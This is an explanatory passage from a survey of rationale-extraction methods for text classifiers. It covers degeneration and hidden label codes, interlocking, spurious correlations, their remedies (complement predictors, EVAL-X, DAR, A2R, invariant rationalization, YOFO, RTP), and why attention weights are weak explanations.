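*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls this failure degeneration. To provoke it, Yu and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' model on beer-review passages about appearance, with penalties for selecting more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The model often selected colours, such as "dark-brown/black color", and reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full passages. Yu and colleagues concluded that the extractor was using some colour words to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. This is plausible but less clear than in the hyphen example, because a beer's colour can affect how reviewers rate its appearance.

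Their remedy adds a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The extractor's loss gains the term

max(0, L_p − L_c + h)

where L_p is the predictor's error, L_c is the complement predictor's error and h is a required margin. In the comma example, the complement predictor receives nearly the whole review, including "wonderful", and does well. If L_p is 0.30, L_c is 0.35 and h is 0.20, the penalty is 0.15. To remove it, the extractor has to take useful words away from the complement predictor, which means putting them in the extract.

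The team also tried giving the extractor a label predicted from the full text. This helps it find relevant words but also makes it easier to encode the answer in the choice of words. The table compares the four combinations. The first two result columns are for full reviews with 10% of the words selected, and precision is measured against the sentences about appearance. The last two are for the appearance passages alone, with extracts averaging eight words. All figures are percentages.

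| Model | Accuracy, full reviews | Precision, full reviews | Accuracy, passages | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor and predictor | 82.05 | 86.14 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| With complement predictor | 83.45 | 86.54 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Extractor with predicted label | 87.10 | 68.37 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| With predicted label and complement predictor | 86.16 | 85.67 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

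Using the predicted label raised accuracy on full reviews almost to the 87.59% of a full-text classifier, but precision fell by almost 18 points. On the passages, a network could predict the label from the unselected words nearly as well as from the extract. Adding the complement predictor restored most of the precision but slightly lowered accuracy. The unselected words still allowed about 73% accuracy, far above chance, so the eight-word extracts left out much of the evidence.

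Degeneration may be less common when the model predicts a rating rather than a class. Yu and colleagues measured 90.1% precision for their reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' model on the original rating task, higher than on the two-class version of the task. They suggest that numerical ratings give the extractor more detailed feedback, so a crude code is less likely to develop.

Zheng and colleagues showed that a complement predictor cannot rule out a hidden code. They imagine an extractor that signals the label by selecting the first word of a positive text and the first two words of a negative one. If the extractor also selects all the genuine evidence, nothing useful is left for the complement predictor, and the extract looks more convincing even though the predictor still relies only on the opening words.

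### An independently trained evaluator

Jethani and colleagues instead checked extracts with a model that never learned the extractor's code. They trained this evaluator, EVAL-X, on randomly masked inputs, keeping or dropping each feature with equal probability. In the review example, a comma would be as likely to remain in a negative review as in a positive one, so the evaluator would learn to treat it as ordinary punctuation. A new model trained on the extractor's own selections would not work as a check, because it could learn the same code.

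In a test of the idea on images, where pixels take the place of words, a jointly trained model called L2X selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The pixel's position served as a code from which L2X's own predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. EVAL-X, given the same pixels, scored 11.4%, close to the 10% expected by chance with ten digits. Accuracy for INVASE, another joint method, fell from 93.1% with its own predictor to 50.3% with EVAL-X.

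The team's alternative, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random selections, so the predictor cannot adapt to the extractor. It scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. In a test of recognising an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the selections from four methods on 50 X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best.

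Random masking keeps about half the input, so EVAL-X is almost never trained on an input reduced to a single pixel. Its score for a very short extract therefore depends on how well it generalises. However, Jethani and colleagues found that it scored extracts much like separate models trained on each feature subset. The drop from 96.0% to 11.4% is also hard to explain unless L2X used a code, because one pixel carries very little information about a digit.

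Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes in text models by trying to predict each model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. Their accuracy was 69.1% for a REINFORCE model on IMDB film reviews (chance is 50%) and 42.4% for HardKuma on news articles with four topics (chance is 25%). Extract length and counts of capital letters and punctuation marks in the extracts also predicted decisions better than the same measures from the full texts. The positions may be informative even if the model uses no code, for example if the main complaint in negative reviews tends to come at the end. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore claim only that nothing prevents a predictor from using these patterns.

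### Sharing an encoder

In the usual design, the predictor's network processes only extracts during training, so it can learn to associate a comma with a label if the extractor selects commas mainly in texts with that label. FR (folded rationalization) uses the same network to compute hidden states for both the extractor and the predictor. A small layer on top selects words from the full text, and another classifies the extract.

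Liu and colleagues argue that sharing a network should stop the extractor from using a comma and a full stop to signal different labels. In a perfectly trained model, adding an uninformative word to a text should not affect which other words the extractor selects. They infer that it does not change the other words' hidden states either, so the uninformative word must pass on the hidden state it receives. All extracts made only of uninformative words then have the same representation, so the predictor, which uses the same network, has to give a comma and a full stop the same output.

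The weak step is inferring from an unchanged selection that the hidden states are unchanged, because different hidden states can lead to the same selection probability. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis mainly concerns idealised models. The theorem also covers only extracts with no informative words, so it would not rule out a code hidden among genuine sentiment words.

In an experiment, a deliberately planted code harmed FR's extracts much less than those of the original design. Before joint training, researchers taught the extractor to select a beer review's first word for one class and leave it out for the other. When this signal indicated the correct class about 75% of the time, the original design later reached 87.6% accuracy on palate ratings, but its extracts had an F1 of only 8.8% against human rationales. FR reached 84.8% accuracy and an F1 of 51.0%. Without the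 planted code, the palate F1 scores were similar, at 65.5% for the original design and 67.0% for FR.

### Checking extracts against a full-text model

The 2023 paper proposes a different remedy, discriminatively aligned rationalization (DAR), after finding that the original design's predictor classified extracts from hotel reviews well but sometimes failed on the full reviews. When judging cleanliness, it labelled every full review negative. Full reviews were unfamiliar input for this predictor, which could explain some errors, but a predictor that had learned what people write about clean and dirty rooms should recognise at least some positive reviews.

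DAR first trains a separate classifier on full texts and freezes its parameters. The extractor then has to choose words from which both the ordinary predictor and the frozen classifier can recover the correct label:

loss = predictor's error on the extract + frozen classifier's error on the extract + length and continuity penalties

The ordinary predictor might learn to infer the rating from an extracted comma, but the frozen classifier learned from whole reviews, in which a comma is little evidence of the rating. Since its parameters no longer change, it cannot learn a code in which the extractor signals the rating by selecting a comma. Earlier remedies trained their additional networks alongside the extractor, so poor extracts could distort what those networks learned too.

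With a planted code of about the same strength as in the FR test, DAR's extracts scored an F1 of 49.7%. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to the quality of the extracts. With BERT on beer appearance, the original design reached 92.1% accuracy but an F1 of 20.5%, while DAR reached 89.9% accuracy and an F1 of 72.8%. DAR's ordinary predictor also handled full reviews well in most cases, even though it had never trained on them.

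These F1 scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness, but they are useful here because a model that selects only punctuation will score badly. DAR's frozen classifier is trained only on full inputs, so it can behave unpredictably on fragments, a weakness that Jethani and colleagues identified in other methods. The extractor might find fragments that push the classifier towards the right label without being good evidence for it.

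### What remains of "faithful by construction"

"Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction", the 2020 paper that introduced FRESH, popularised the phrase "faithful by construction" for models that classify only from an extract. The phrase accurately describes the predictor's input, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that the extract explains the whole decision.

Zheng and colleagues make this objection with a three-part model. An ordinary classifier reads the full text and predicts its sentiment. An extractor then selects the three most positive words if the prediction is positive, or the three most negative if it is negative, and a final predictor repeats the prediction. A single network could learn to imitate the first two parts. The result would look like a normal extract-then-predict model with sensible extracts, but nobody would know why the hidden classifier reached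 its decision. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the extract is no easier to interpret than the process that selected it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers may take highlighted words as a summary made before the decision or as evidence chosen to support a decision already made. An extractor trained on the labels guarantees neither, because it may choose a label first and signal it to the predictor through the words it highlights. They propose that a classifier first predict from the full text. An extractor then selects words, and the system checks that the same classifier gives the same answer from those words alone. This guarantees that the highlighted words support the decision, though other words may also have contributed. They also train the classifier on randomly highlighted texts to prepare it for short extracts.

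Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, also start from a full-text classifier but train no extractor. They adjust a mask separately for each text until the classifier scores the selected words highly for the chosen class and the remaining words poorly. The classifier's parameters stay fixed, so it cannot learn to infer the class from the pattern of selection. The method achieved state-of-the-art results on a task that involves selecting whole paragraphs as rationales. As with DAR, the classifier may respond oddly to partial texts, so the method adds noise and encourages connected passages to reduce this risk.

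Both alternatives explain a prediction made from the full text, so they give up the guarantee that the predictor used only the extract. That guarantee has some value. If the extract is only "acting is superb", the predictor cannot have weighed the acting against the dragging plot. The complaint about the plot could still have influenced the extractor, and a developer can partly check this by replacing "drags" and running the extractor again. If the extract stays the same, the prediction must too, which a heat map over the full text does not guarantee.

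Restricting the predictor to the extract also makes crude codes between the extractor and the predictor easy to spot. If the predictor receives only a comma and still classifies sentiment correctly 92% of the time, the extractor must have already determined the label, because a comma expresses no sentiment. The code is much harder to detect when the extract consists of words like "superb", which a reader would expect to see.

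## Why joint training can settle on the wrong words

An extract-then-predict model can select the wrong words even when its extractor does not encode the label in its choice of words. One cause is interlocking, in which the predictor adapts to poor extracts and training then no longer pushes the extractor to change them. Another is spurious correlation, which can lead even a perfectly trained model to select words that predict the label but are not the reason for it. For example, praise of a beer's taste can predict its smell rating.

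### How interlocking happens

In a simplified example, every beer review has two sentences, one about smell and one about colour, and the extractor passes only one of them to the predictor, which has to predict the smell rating. Early in training, the extractor happens to select the colour sentence almost every time, so the predictor learns what it can from colour. The table gives invented losses for the four possible combinations.

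| | Predictor fitted to smell sentences | Predictor fitted to colour sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor selects smell | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Extractor selects colour | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The best combination of extractor and predictor has a loss of 0.3, but training has reached one with a loss of 0.5. If only the extractor changes, switching to the smell sentence, the loss rises to 1.2 because the predictor has never learned from such sentences. If only the predictor changes, the loss rises to 1.5. Both have to change together for the loss to fall.

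Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, traced the problem to the shape of the loss. Let p be the probability that the extractor selects the smell sentence. For a fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in p. In the example it is 1.5 − 1.2p for the predictor fitted to smell and 0.5 + 0.7p for the one fitted to colour. If training always uses the better of the two predictors, the extractor faces the loss

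L*(p) = min(1.5 − 1.2p, 0.5 + 0.7p)

The loss is 0.5 when p is 0, rises to about 0.87 when p is 0.53, and falls to 0.3 when p is 1. Gradient descent that starts near p = 0 returns to 0, because every small step towards the smell sentence raises the loss.

A real predictor has far more than two possible settings, but the minimum of any number of straight lines is still concave (it bends downwards). The lowest points of a concave curve are at its ends. The paper proves that the extractor's loss has this shape for any number of sentences. Concavity makes a trap possible but doesn't guarantee one, because a concave curve can also fall all the way from one end to the other.

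### A second predictor with soft weights

Soft weighting can avoid this trap because the predictor receives both sentences, each with some weight, and keeps learning about both. Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the loss is convex in the weights and so has no inferior local minimum. First, for a fixed predictor, the loss must curve upwards as the weights change. Second, the extra loss from using a predictor fitted to different weights must grow no faster than that curve. Real networks may not meet these conditions.

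The drawback is that the best soft weights are usually above zero for both sentences, because the predictor can use both. The colour sentence may even get the larger weight, although the smell sentence would be the better choice if the predictor could use only one.

The team's remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), trains a soft and a hard predictor together. The extractor gives the parts of the text weights that sum to one. The soft predictor computes hidden states from the whole text and averages them with these weights. The model also keeps the highest-weighted share of the text as the extract, from which the hard predictor classifies. The parts have different losses:

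extractor and soft predictor: L_soft + λ JS

hard predictor: L_hard + λ JS

L_soft and L_hard are the two prediction errors. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two predictors give the same class probabilities and grows as they differ. The extractor learns mainly from a predictor with access to the whole text, while the JS term discourages weights that work only when the predictor can also use the unselected words. After training, the model classifies from the extract alone, without the soft predictor.

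To provoke interlocking, the team first trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data. That sentence usually describes appearance. It contained the human rationale for aroma in only 0.5% of test reviews, and for palate in 0.2%. The table shows the F1 of the final extracts against human rationales, in percent.

| Aspect | Passes on opening sentences | Original design | A2R |
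|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 |
| Aroma | 15 | 49.3 | 51.7 |
| Aroma | 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 |
| Palate | 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 |
| Palate | 15 | 1.3 | 27.7 |
| Palate | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A2R recovered in most cases but failed completely in the last one. The team repeated that run with λ set to zero, so only the soft predictor guided the extractor, but F1 was still only 2.2%. They suggest the predictor's gradients had become too small to be useful, which would be a different problem from interlocking. Either way, the convexity result did not ensure a good outcome in practice.

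On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised F1 from 65.9% to 70.0% for aroma and from 51.0% to 58.0% for palate, but made almost no difference for appearance. The original design showed signs of interlocking on aroma and palate. For the first seven passes, it selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of the reviews.

Later papers treat A2R as a partial solution. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that A2R cannot guarantee an escape from interlocking and needs a well-chosen λ, although Yu, Zhang and colleagues had found that values between 0.1 and 2 worked reasonably well. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that existing remedies only reduce the problem. Their method, GenSPP, trains the extractor and predictor separately and uses a genetic search, which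 tries many candidate solutions and builds new ones from the best. They report better results than several competitors on one artificial and one real dataset.

### Words that predict the label but are not the reason for it

In the hardest palate test, the original design selected the first sentence of every review and still classified 75.6% of the reviews correctly. It could do this because the ratings of different aspects are correlated, at 63.5% on average, which is why Lei and colleagues had filtered their training reviews. Without such filtering, training may reward an extractor for selecting praise of the taste to predict a smell rating.

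*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small example. A review contains three passages, each favourable or unfavourable: one on smell, one on palate and one giving an overall verdict. The smell passage determines the smell rating, apart from some noise. The overall verdict partly reflects that rating, and the palate passage is correlated with the other two passages. With the paper's probabilities, each passage matches the smell rating exactly 90% of the time, so training an extractor to choose one passage does not favour the one on smell.

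Whether such a choice is a bad explanation depends on what the reader wants to know. Chang and colleagues accept that the extract may still be faithful to the model's behaviour. Dai and Goebel defend these extracts with the example of a model that predicts cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. The name is a poor medical reason, but a reader who sees it in the extract has reason to distrust the prediction. A reader who wants to know why a beer got its smell rating still needs a model that relies on the smell passage.

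Invariant rationalization tries to produce such a model by comparing groups of training examples, called environments. In the second environment of the example, 60% of smell passages are favourable instead of 50%. A favourable smell passage still goes with a positive rating 90% of the time. For a favourable overall verdict the figure rises from 90% to 92.6%, because positive ratings are now more common, and for a favourable palate passage it rises to 91.2%. Only the smell passage has the same relationship to the rating in both environments.

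The objective makes this stability a condition:

maximise I(Y; Z) subject to Y ⊥ E | Z

Here Z is the extract, Y is the label, E is the environment, and I measures how much the extract reveals about the label. The condition requires that knowing the environment does not help predict the label once the extract is known.

In practice, the model has two predictors that receive the same extract, and one of them also receives the environment. The extractor's loss is

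L_i + λ max(0, L_i − L_e)

where L_i is the error without the environment and L_e the error with it. If palate extracts give L_i = 0.40 and L_e = 0.34, the total with λ = 1 is 0.46. If smell extracts give 0.42 with or without the environment, the total is 0.42. The extractor then prefers the smell passage, even though the palate passage alone predicts the label slightly better.

Chang and colleagues tested this on IMDB film reviews by adding a comma or a full stop to each. The mark agreed with the label in 90% of reviews in one half of the training data and 70% in the other, but in only 10% and 30% of reviews in the two halves of the test data. The original design selected the added mark in 78.2% of test reviews and reached 72.3% accuracy. The invariant model never selected it and reached 87.1%.

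For beer, the team deliberately trained on reviews with highly correlated ratings. With 20-word extracts, the invariant model raised F1 over the original design from 12.3% to 53.5% for appearance, from 34.3% to 42.6% for aroma and from 21.6% to 48.0% for palate. Adding a complement predictor to the original design instead gave 14.5%, 35.8% and 22.6%. A complement predictor makes the extractor collect all the predictive words, so it cannot separate words that explain a rating from words that merely correlate with it. People who saw only the extracts were also best at guessing which aspect was being rated when the extracts came from the invariant model.

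The method works only if the environments differ in a way that exposes the correlation. Otherwise, both predictors do equally well and the penalty disappears. The beer experiment grouped reviews into environments by how well the other ratings predicted the target rating, so the researchers already knew where the misleading evidence would come from. They suggest that environments could be based on the brand of beer instead. Later comparisons were less favourable. Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Forward Once*, cite results on correlated beer reviews in which the invariant model, selecting 20% of the words, beat the original design on appearance (62.8% against 42.0%) but lost to it on aroma (37.5% against 43.5%).

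### Correlations that the extractor creates

Filtering the data or comparing environments deals with correlations already in the text. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the extractor can create new correlations in clean data.

Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain a full stop, so its presence carries no information about the label. An untrained extractor might by chance select a full stop from 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. Then 60% of the extracts containing a full stop come from positive reviews. Once the predictor learns this correlation, the extractor can lower the loss by selecting full stops more often from positive reviews and less often from negative ones, which strengthens the correlation. In symbols, P(Y | T) = P(Y) for the full stop T in the original data, but P(Y | T, g) can differ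 from P(Y) once the extractor g has made its selections. Degeneration could therefore begin with a chance imbalance in the extracts.

To show how easily a predictor picks up such patterns, Liu and colleagues trained an extractor just to select about 10% of each beer review, without rewarding it for choosing useful words. A predictor trained on these extracts reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews scored about 58% on the same extracts, which suggests that the extracts contained little real evidence about the rating.

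The experiment supports only part of the argument. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised chance features of the training set instead of learning a pattern that the extractor had created. Short fragments were also unfamiliar to the full-text classifier, which could explain some of its errors. Even so, a predictor that fits meaningless extracts this well in training can give the extractor misleading feedback.

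The remedy, called A2I, adds a third network, the attacker, which looks for words in each review that make the predictor choose the wrong class. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as positive, the attacker selects full stops from negative reviews. The predictor then learns to give each class a 50% probability when it sees only the attacker's selection, so it no longer treats a full stop as evidence of a positive review.

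Liu and colleagues argue that the predictor will not unlearn real evidence when the attacker selects it, such as a complaint in a positive review. Their reason is that favourable phrases are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. If "lovely aroma" comes equally often from the extractor, with a target of 1, and from the attacker, with a target of 0.5, the predictor learns to output the average, 0.75, which is less confident but still positive.

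With extracts of about 10% of the words, A2I raised the original design's F1 on beer reviews from 48.8% to 57.8% for appearance, from 63.7% to 66.6% for aroma and from 58.7% to 62.0% for palate. For the service aspect of hotel reviews, F1 rose from 33.5% to 47.1%. Adding A2I to FR, in which the extractor and predictor share a network, also improved every beer result. Each text experiment used a single random seed, so the smaller gains may be partly due to chance, although F1 rose in all of these comparisons.

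The attacker usually succeeded against ordinary predictors, but only about half the time against predictors trained to resist it. Some successful attacks may have used real complaints or praise, so this result does not prove that the ordinary predictors relied on meaningless patterns.

### Transformers and unstable results

Most of these experiments used small recurrent networks, and replacing them with BERT has had contradictory effects. For beer appearance, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 20.0% for the original design with BERT and 26.4% for FR. Jiang and colleagues obtained 71.2% with their own BERT version of the original design, and sharing the network reduced this to 20.4%. Their extracts were somewhat longer, at about 14% of the text compared with a target of 10%, but this cannot easily explain the 51-point difference between the two versions of the original design. The difference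 suggests that the results of joint training depend heavily on details of the implementation.

Three newer methods change the training more fundamentally. Two stop the classifier from depending on the extracts during training. The third keeps the original design but adds a teacher for the extractor.

### Predicting and selecting in one pass

You Only Forward Once (YOFO), a method by Jiang and colleagues, targets both interlocking and spurious correlation. A single BERT model starts with the full text and drops tokens over its twelve layers. The remaining tokens form the rationale, and the model classifies from a marker that represents the whole text and is never dropped. Because the same model selects and classifies, there is no separate predictor to adapt to poor extracts. Training uses Gumbel-softmax to choose the tokens and penalizes selections that are scattered or miss the target length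 at each layer.

On the decorrelated beer reviews, with extracts about as long as the human rationales, YOFO reached an F1 of 89.2% for appearance, 91.0% for aroma and 79.2% for palate, compared with 82.8%, 73.9% and 63.8% for the original design with BERT. On hotel reviews, YOFO scored between 52% and 58%. Jiang and colleagues attribute these lower scores partly to incomplete annotation. In one review, annotators marked "good location" but not the remark that the hotel was close to a lake.

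On correlated beer reviews, used to test for spurious correlation, YOFO scored 75.4%, 77.5% and 67.4% on the three aspects with 10% of the words, compared with 65.0%, 62.8% and 61.1% for the best earlier method. Some of this advantage may come from BERT itself, because the comparison did not include a BERT version of the original design. A model that classifies from the full text can still use comments about taste to predict the smell rating, and YOFO's loss does not discourage this.

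In the interlocking test with opening sentences, YOFO's F1 stayed between 89.0% and 89.7% for aroma and between 77.5% and 79.9% for palate. However, the test was designed to mislead a separate predictor, and YOFO does not have one.

YOFO gives up the guarantee that unselected words cannot affect the prediction. By the time it drops a word, the hidden states of the remaining tokens may already contain information from that word. Jiang and colleagues accept this and require only that a rationale support the prediction. To check this, they trained a separate BERT classifier on the extracts YOFO selected for appearance. It reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for one trained on full reviews and 75.9% for always choosing the more common class.

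The words YOFO keeps also depend on the layers at which it drops the others. When it removed words gradually between the third and sixth layers, its appearance extracts had an F1 of 81.1% and its validation accuracy was 88.0%. When it did so between the ninth and twelfth layers, F1 fell to 46.4% while accuracy rose to 89.7%. The hidden states of different tokens become very similar in the last two layers, so the model can classify well from almost any of them, and the tokens that remain are weak evidence of which words mattered.

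YOFO's test accuracy on the decorrelated beer reviews, between 85% and 89%, is hard to interpret because the annotated test set is so unbalanced. For aroma, it has 848 positive and 29 negative reviews, so a classifier that always predicted "positive" would score 96.7%.

### A classifier that learns to mask its own input

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, by Brinner and Zarrieß, presents the rationalized transformer predictor (RTP), which also uses one model and aims to prevent interlocking. The model learns to classify from full texts only, so its classifier never adapts to poor extracts. In a single pass, it classifies the text and produces a separate mask for each class, with a value between 0 and 1 for every token.

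To train the masks, RTP creates two altered copies of the text for each correct class c:

x_c = m_c · x + (1 − m_c) · b

x̄_c = (1 − m_c) · x + m_c · b

Here x stands for the token vectors, m_c for the mask and b for an uninformative vector such as padding. A token with a mask value of 0.8 keeps 80% of its vector in the first copy and 20% in the second. The loss is lower when the model still predicts the correct label from the first copy and gives class c a probability below a small threshold on the second. These extra passes improve the masks but do not train the classifier to do better on altered texts. Because the mask values are continuous, training does not need sampling or REINFORCE.

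Each token also affects its neighbours' mask values, so that the model selects phrases instead of scattered words. The model gives token i a strength w_i and a width σ_i, and the token adds w_i exp(−d²/σ_i) to the score of each token d places away. For example, a token with strength 2 and width 4 adds 2 to its own score and about 0.74 to the score of a token two places away.

The experiments used film reviews and INAS, a set of 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology, each labelled with one or more of ten hypotheses. Separate masks for each class are useful for INAS because different sentences may support different hypotheses. The table includes two of the rival methods. Overlap is the F1 score between the human rationales and extracts of the same length.

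| Data and method | Classification F1 | Overlap with human rationales | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original design | 0.930 | 0.508 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| Film reviews, A2R | 0.955 | 0.486 | 0.109 | 0.320 |
| Film reviews, RTP | 0.975 | 0.544 | −0.029 | 0.851 |
| INAS, original design | 0.753 | 0.270 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| INAS, A2R | 0.654 | 0.264 | 0.128 | 0.338 |
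| INAS, RTP | 0.777 | 0.416 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

RTP classified about as well as an ordinary transformer, which scored 0.965 and 0.776. It scored much higher on comprehensiveness than the other two methods, but its training loss closely resembles that score. Both reward a large fall in probability when the rationale is removed. On INAS, RTP's sufficiency was worse than the original design's. A2R's rationales overlapped less with human rationales than the original design's did on both datasets, so its earlier advantage on beer reviews did not carry over.

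RTP does not target spurious correlation. If the full-text classifier relies on words about taste to predict a beer's smell rating, a faithful mask should highlight those words. Like YOFO, RTP also loses the guarantee that the prediction used only the extract.

### Learning from a stronger rationale model

Dai and Goebel's method, REKD, keeps that guarantee and targets the mutual dependence that causes interlocking. They expected this dependence to affect smaller models more. On IMDB, classifying extracts instead of full reviews lowered accuracy by 0.002 for BERT Base and by 0.014 for the smaller BERT Mini. This fits their explanation, although smaller models may simply need more words to classify well.

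In REKD, a small student model learns partly by matching the selections and predictions of a larger teacher model. This gives the student a useful signal from the start about which words to select, even while its own predictor is poor. As the temperature falls during training, the teacher's selections become sharper and the student has to match them more precisely.

BERT Small's accuracy rose from 0.881 to 0.906 with a teacher, above the 0.889 it reached on full reviews. The largest gains were in image classification, where the models selected about 15% of the patches in each picture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the smallest model improved from 0.797 to 0.936. The standard deviation over ten runs fell from 0.054 to 0.003, as one would expect if some runs without a teacher had settled on poor selections.

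None of these scores shows whether the students selected better words. Dai and Goebel chose not to measure overlap with human rationales, because a faithful extract may expose a bias that no annotator would mark as a reason. They instead judged the extracts by accuracy at a fixed length, but accuracy can also rise when the extractor encodes the label in its choice of words. They acknowledge this risk and argue that a validated teacher limits it by giving the student less freedom to invent its own code. However, a student that matches its teacher's selections will also copy any code or spurious correlation in them.

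## How attention weights are computed and read as word importance

Like A2R's soft predictor, a classifier with pooling attention predicts from a weighted average of hidden states, but the classifier never reduces the text to an extract.

### Pooling attention over a recurrent network

Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, use a typical design. It starts with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions and has learned gates to control how much it carries over from one word to the next. The LSTM produces a hidden state h_i for each word i, and the model then computes

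u_i = tanh(W h_i + b)

s_i = u_i · q

α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

ŷ = classifier(Σ α_i h_i)

W, b and q are learned and stay the same for every text. The first line transforms the hidden state, and the second takes the dot product of the result with q to get a single score. The softmax in the third line turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The model then uses these weights to average the original hidden states and passes the average to a small network that predicts the label.

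Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the text had a fourth word with a score of 2, the first word's weight would fall to 0.40 although its score had not changed. A weight therefore measures a word's share within one text, so a weight of 0.1 means something different in a tweet than in a long review.

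Every step in computing attention weights is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute gradients for all the parameters without the sampling that a hard mask requires. The training data contain labels but no annotations of individual words, so gradient descent adjusts the attention weights only to improve the prediction.

A heat map shades each word in proportion to its weight. With the weights above, the first word would be dark, the second much paler and the third almost white. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, show such a map for a film review that includes the words "what a waste of time". The classifier gave the review a score of 0.01, close to the negative end of the scale, and the map highlights "waste". Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that gave the same prediction, although they note that it is tempting to conclude from the map that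 "waste" was largely responsible.

### What the weights leave out

A softmax weight is never negative, so it cannot show which class a word favours. That depends on the classifier applied after the averaging step. If the classifier is a single linear layer, the class score for the whole text, leaving out any constant term, is Σ α_i c_i, where α_i is the attention weight on hidden state i and c_i is the score the layer would compute from that state alone. For example, if "superb" has c = 3, "drags" has c = −3, and each has a weight of 0.4, then "superb" adds 1.2 to the positive score and "drags" subtracts 1.2. A heat map of the weights gives both words the same colour.

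*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a trained sentiment model reads a review that calls a film great and says it is too bad the film is not available on home video. The model assigned its three largest attention weights to "great", "too" and "bad", so a reader could use the same heat map to justify either a positive or a negative label.

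The weights also don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. A hidden state close to zero adds little to the average even if its weight is large. For example, a state with a weight of 0.6 and c = 0.1 adds 0.06 to the class score, while one with a weight of 0.2 and c = 2 adds 0.4. If the final layer is linear, a developer can correct for both sign and size by displaying α_i c_i instead of α_i.

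That correction still applies to hidden states, and because these also contain information from other words, the weights can be almost irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose a text has three words and only one of them is real evidence for the positive class, but the LSTM has spread that evidence across all three hidden states. They have class scores of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. With the weights from before,

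0.665 × 1.2 + 0.245 × 1.1 + 0.090 × 1.0 = 1.16

which σ turns into a probability of 0.76. Reversing the weights to 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 gives a score of 1.04 and a probability of 0.74. The darkest word on the heat map changes from the first to the third, while the prediction hardly moves. The evidence could have come from any of the three words.

If the evidence instead stays in the first hidden state, the class scores are 3, 0 and 0. The original weights give 0.665 × 3 = 2.00 and a probability of 0.88, while the reversed weights give 0.27 and a probability of 0.57. Here the weights strongly affect the prediction, and the large weight on the first word correctly identifies the source of the evidence. Both cases begin with the same heat map, so a reader cannot tell from the map alone which one applies.

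Jain and Wallace compared an LSTM classifier with a simpler one in which each hidden state depended on a single word. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word. On IMDB film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 for the LSTM and about 0.65 for the simpler model, where 1 means identical rankings. Part of the difference follows from the mathematics. They held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so in the simpler model each word's gradient contains its own weight as a factor. In the LSTM, a word also affects the prediction through other words' hidden states, and its own weight does not reflect that influence.

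Even with context removed, the weights may not point to the evidence. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) used artificial examples with nine segments, only one of which determined the class. The model scored each segment separately and classified from the weighted average, so no segment contained information from another. In one test, the model reached 100% accuracy but gave the deciding segment the highest weight in only about 67% of examples.

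The model learned to give the deciding segment a high weight for two of the three classes. For the third class, an irrelevant segment often got more weight, and the classifier learned to recognise the resulting average. Similarly, a sentiment model could give praise a high weight when a review contains any, give the weight to filler words otherwise, and predict "negative" from the filler. Pandey and colleagues chose simple two-dimensional data to expose this failure, so their result shows that it can arise in ordinary training but not how common it is in text.

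### Self-attention in transformers

Pooling attention computes one set of weights, just before the prediction. A transformer computes weights throughout the network, and a separate set for every token. Each token's vector e_t goes through three learned transformations, which produce a query, a key and a value:

q_t = W_q e_t, k_t = W_k e_t, v_t = W_v e_t

To update token s, the model compares that token's query with every token's key and averages the values:

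α_{s,t} = exp(q_s · k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q_s · k_u / √d)

output for s = Σ_t α_{s,t} v_t

Here d is the number of entries in a key. If d is 64 and a query's dot products with three keys are 16, 8 and 0, dividing by √64 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, and so the same weights as before. In pooling attention, q is a fixed vector that the model learns. In self-attention, each token being updated has its own query, which depends on the text, so the weights form a matrix with one row for each of these tokens.

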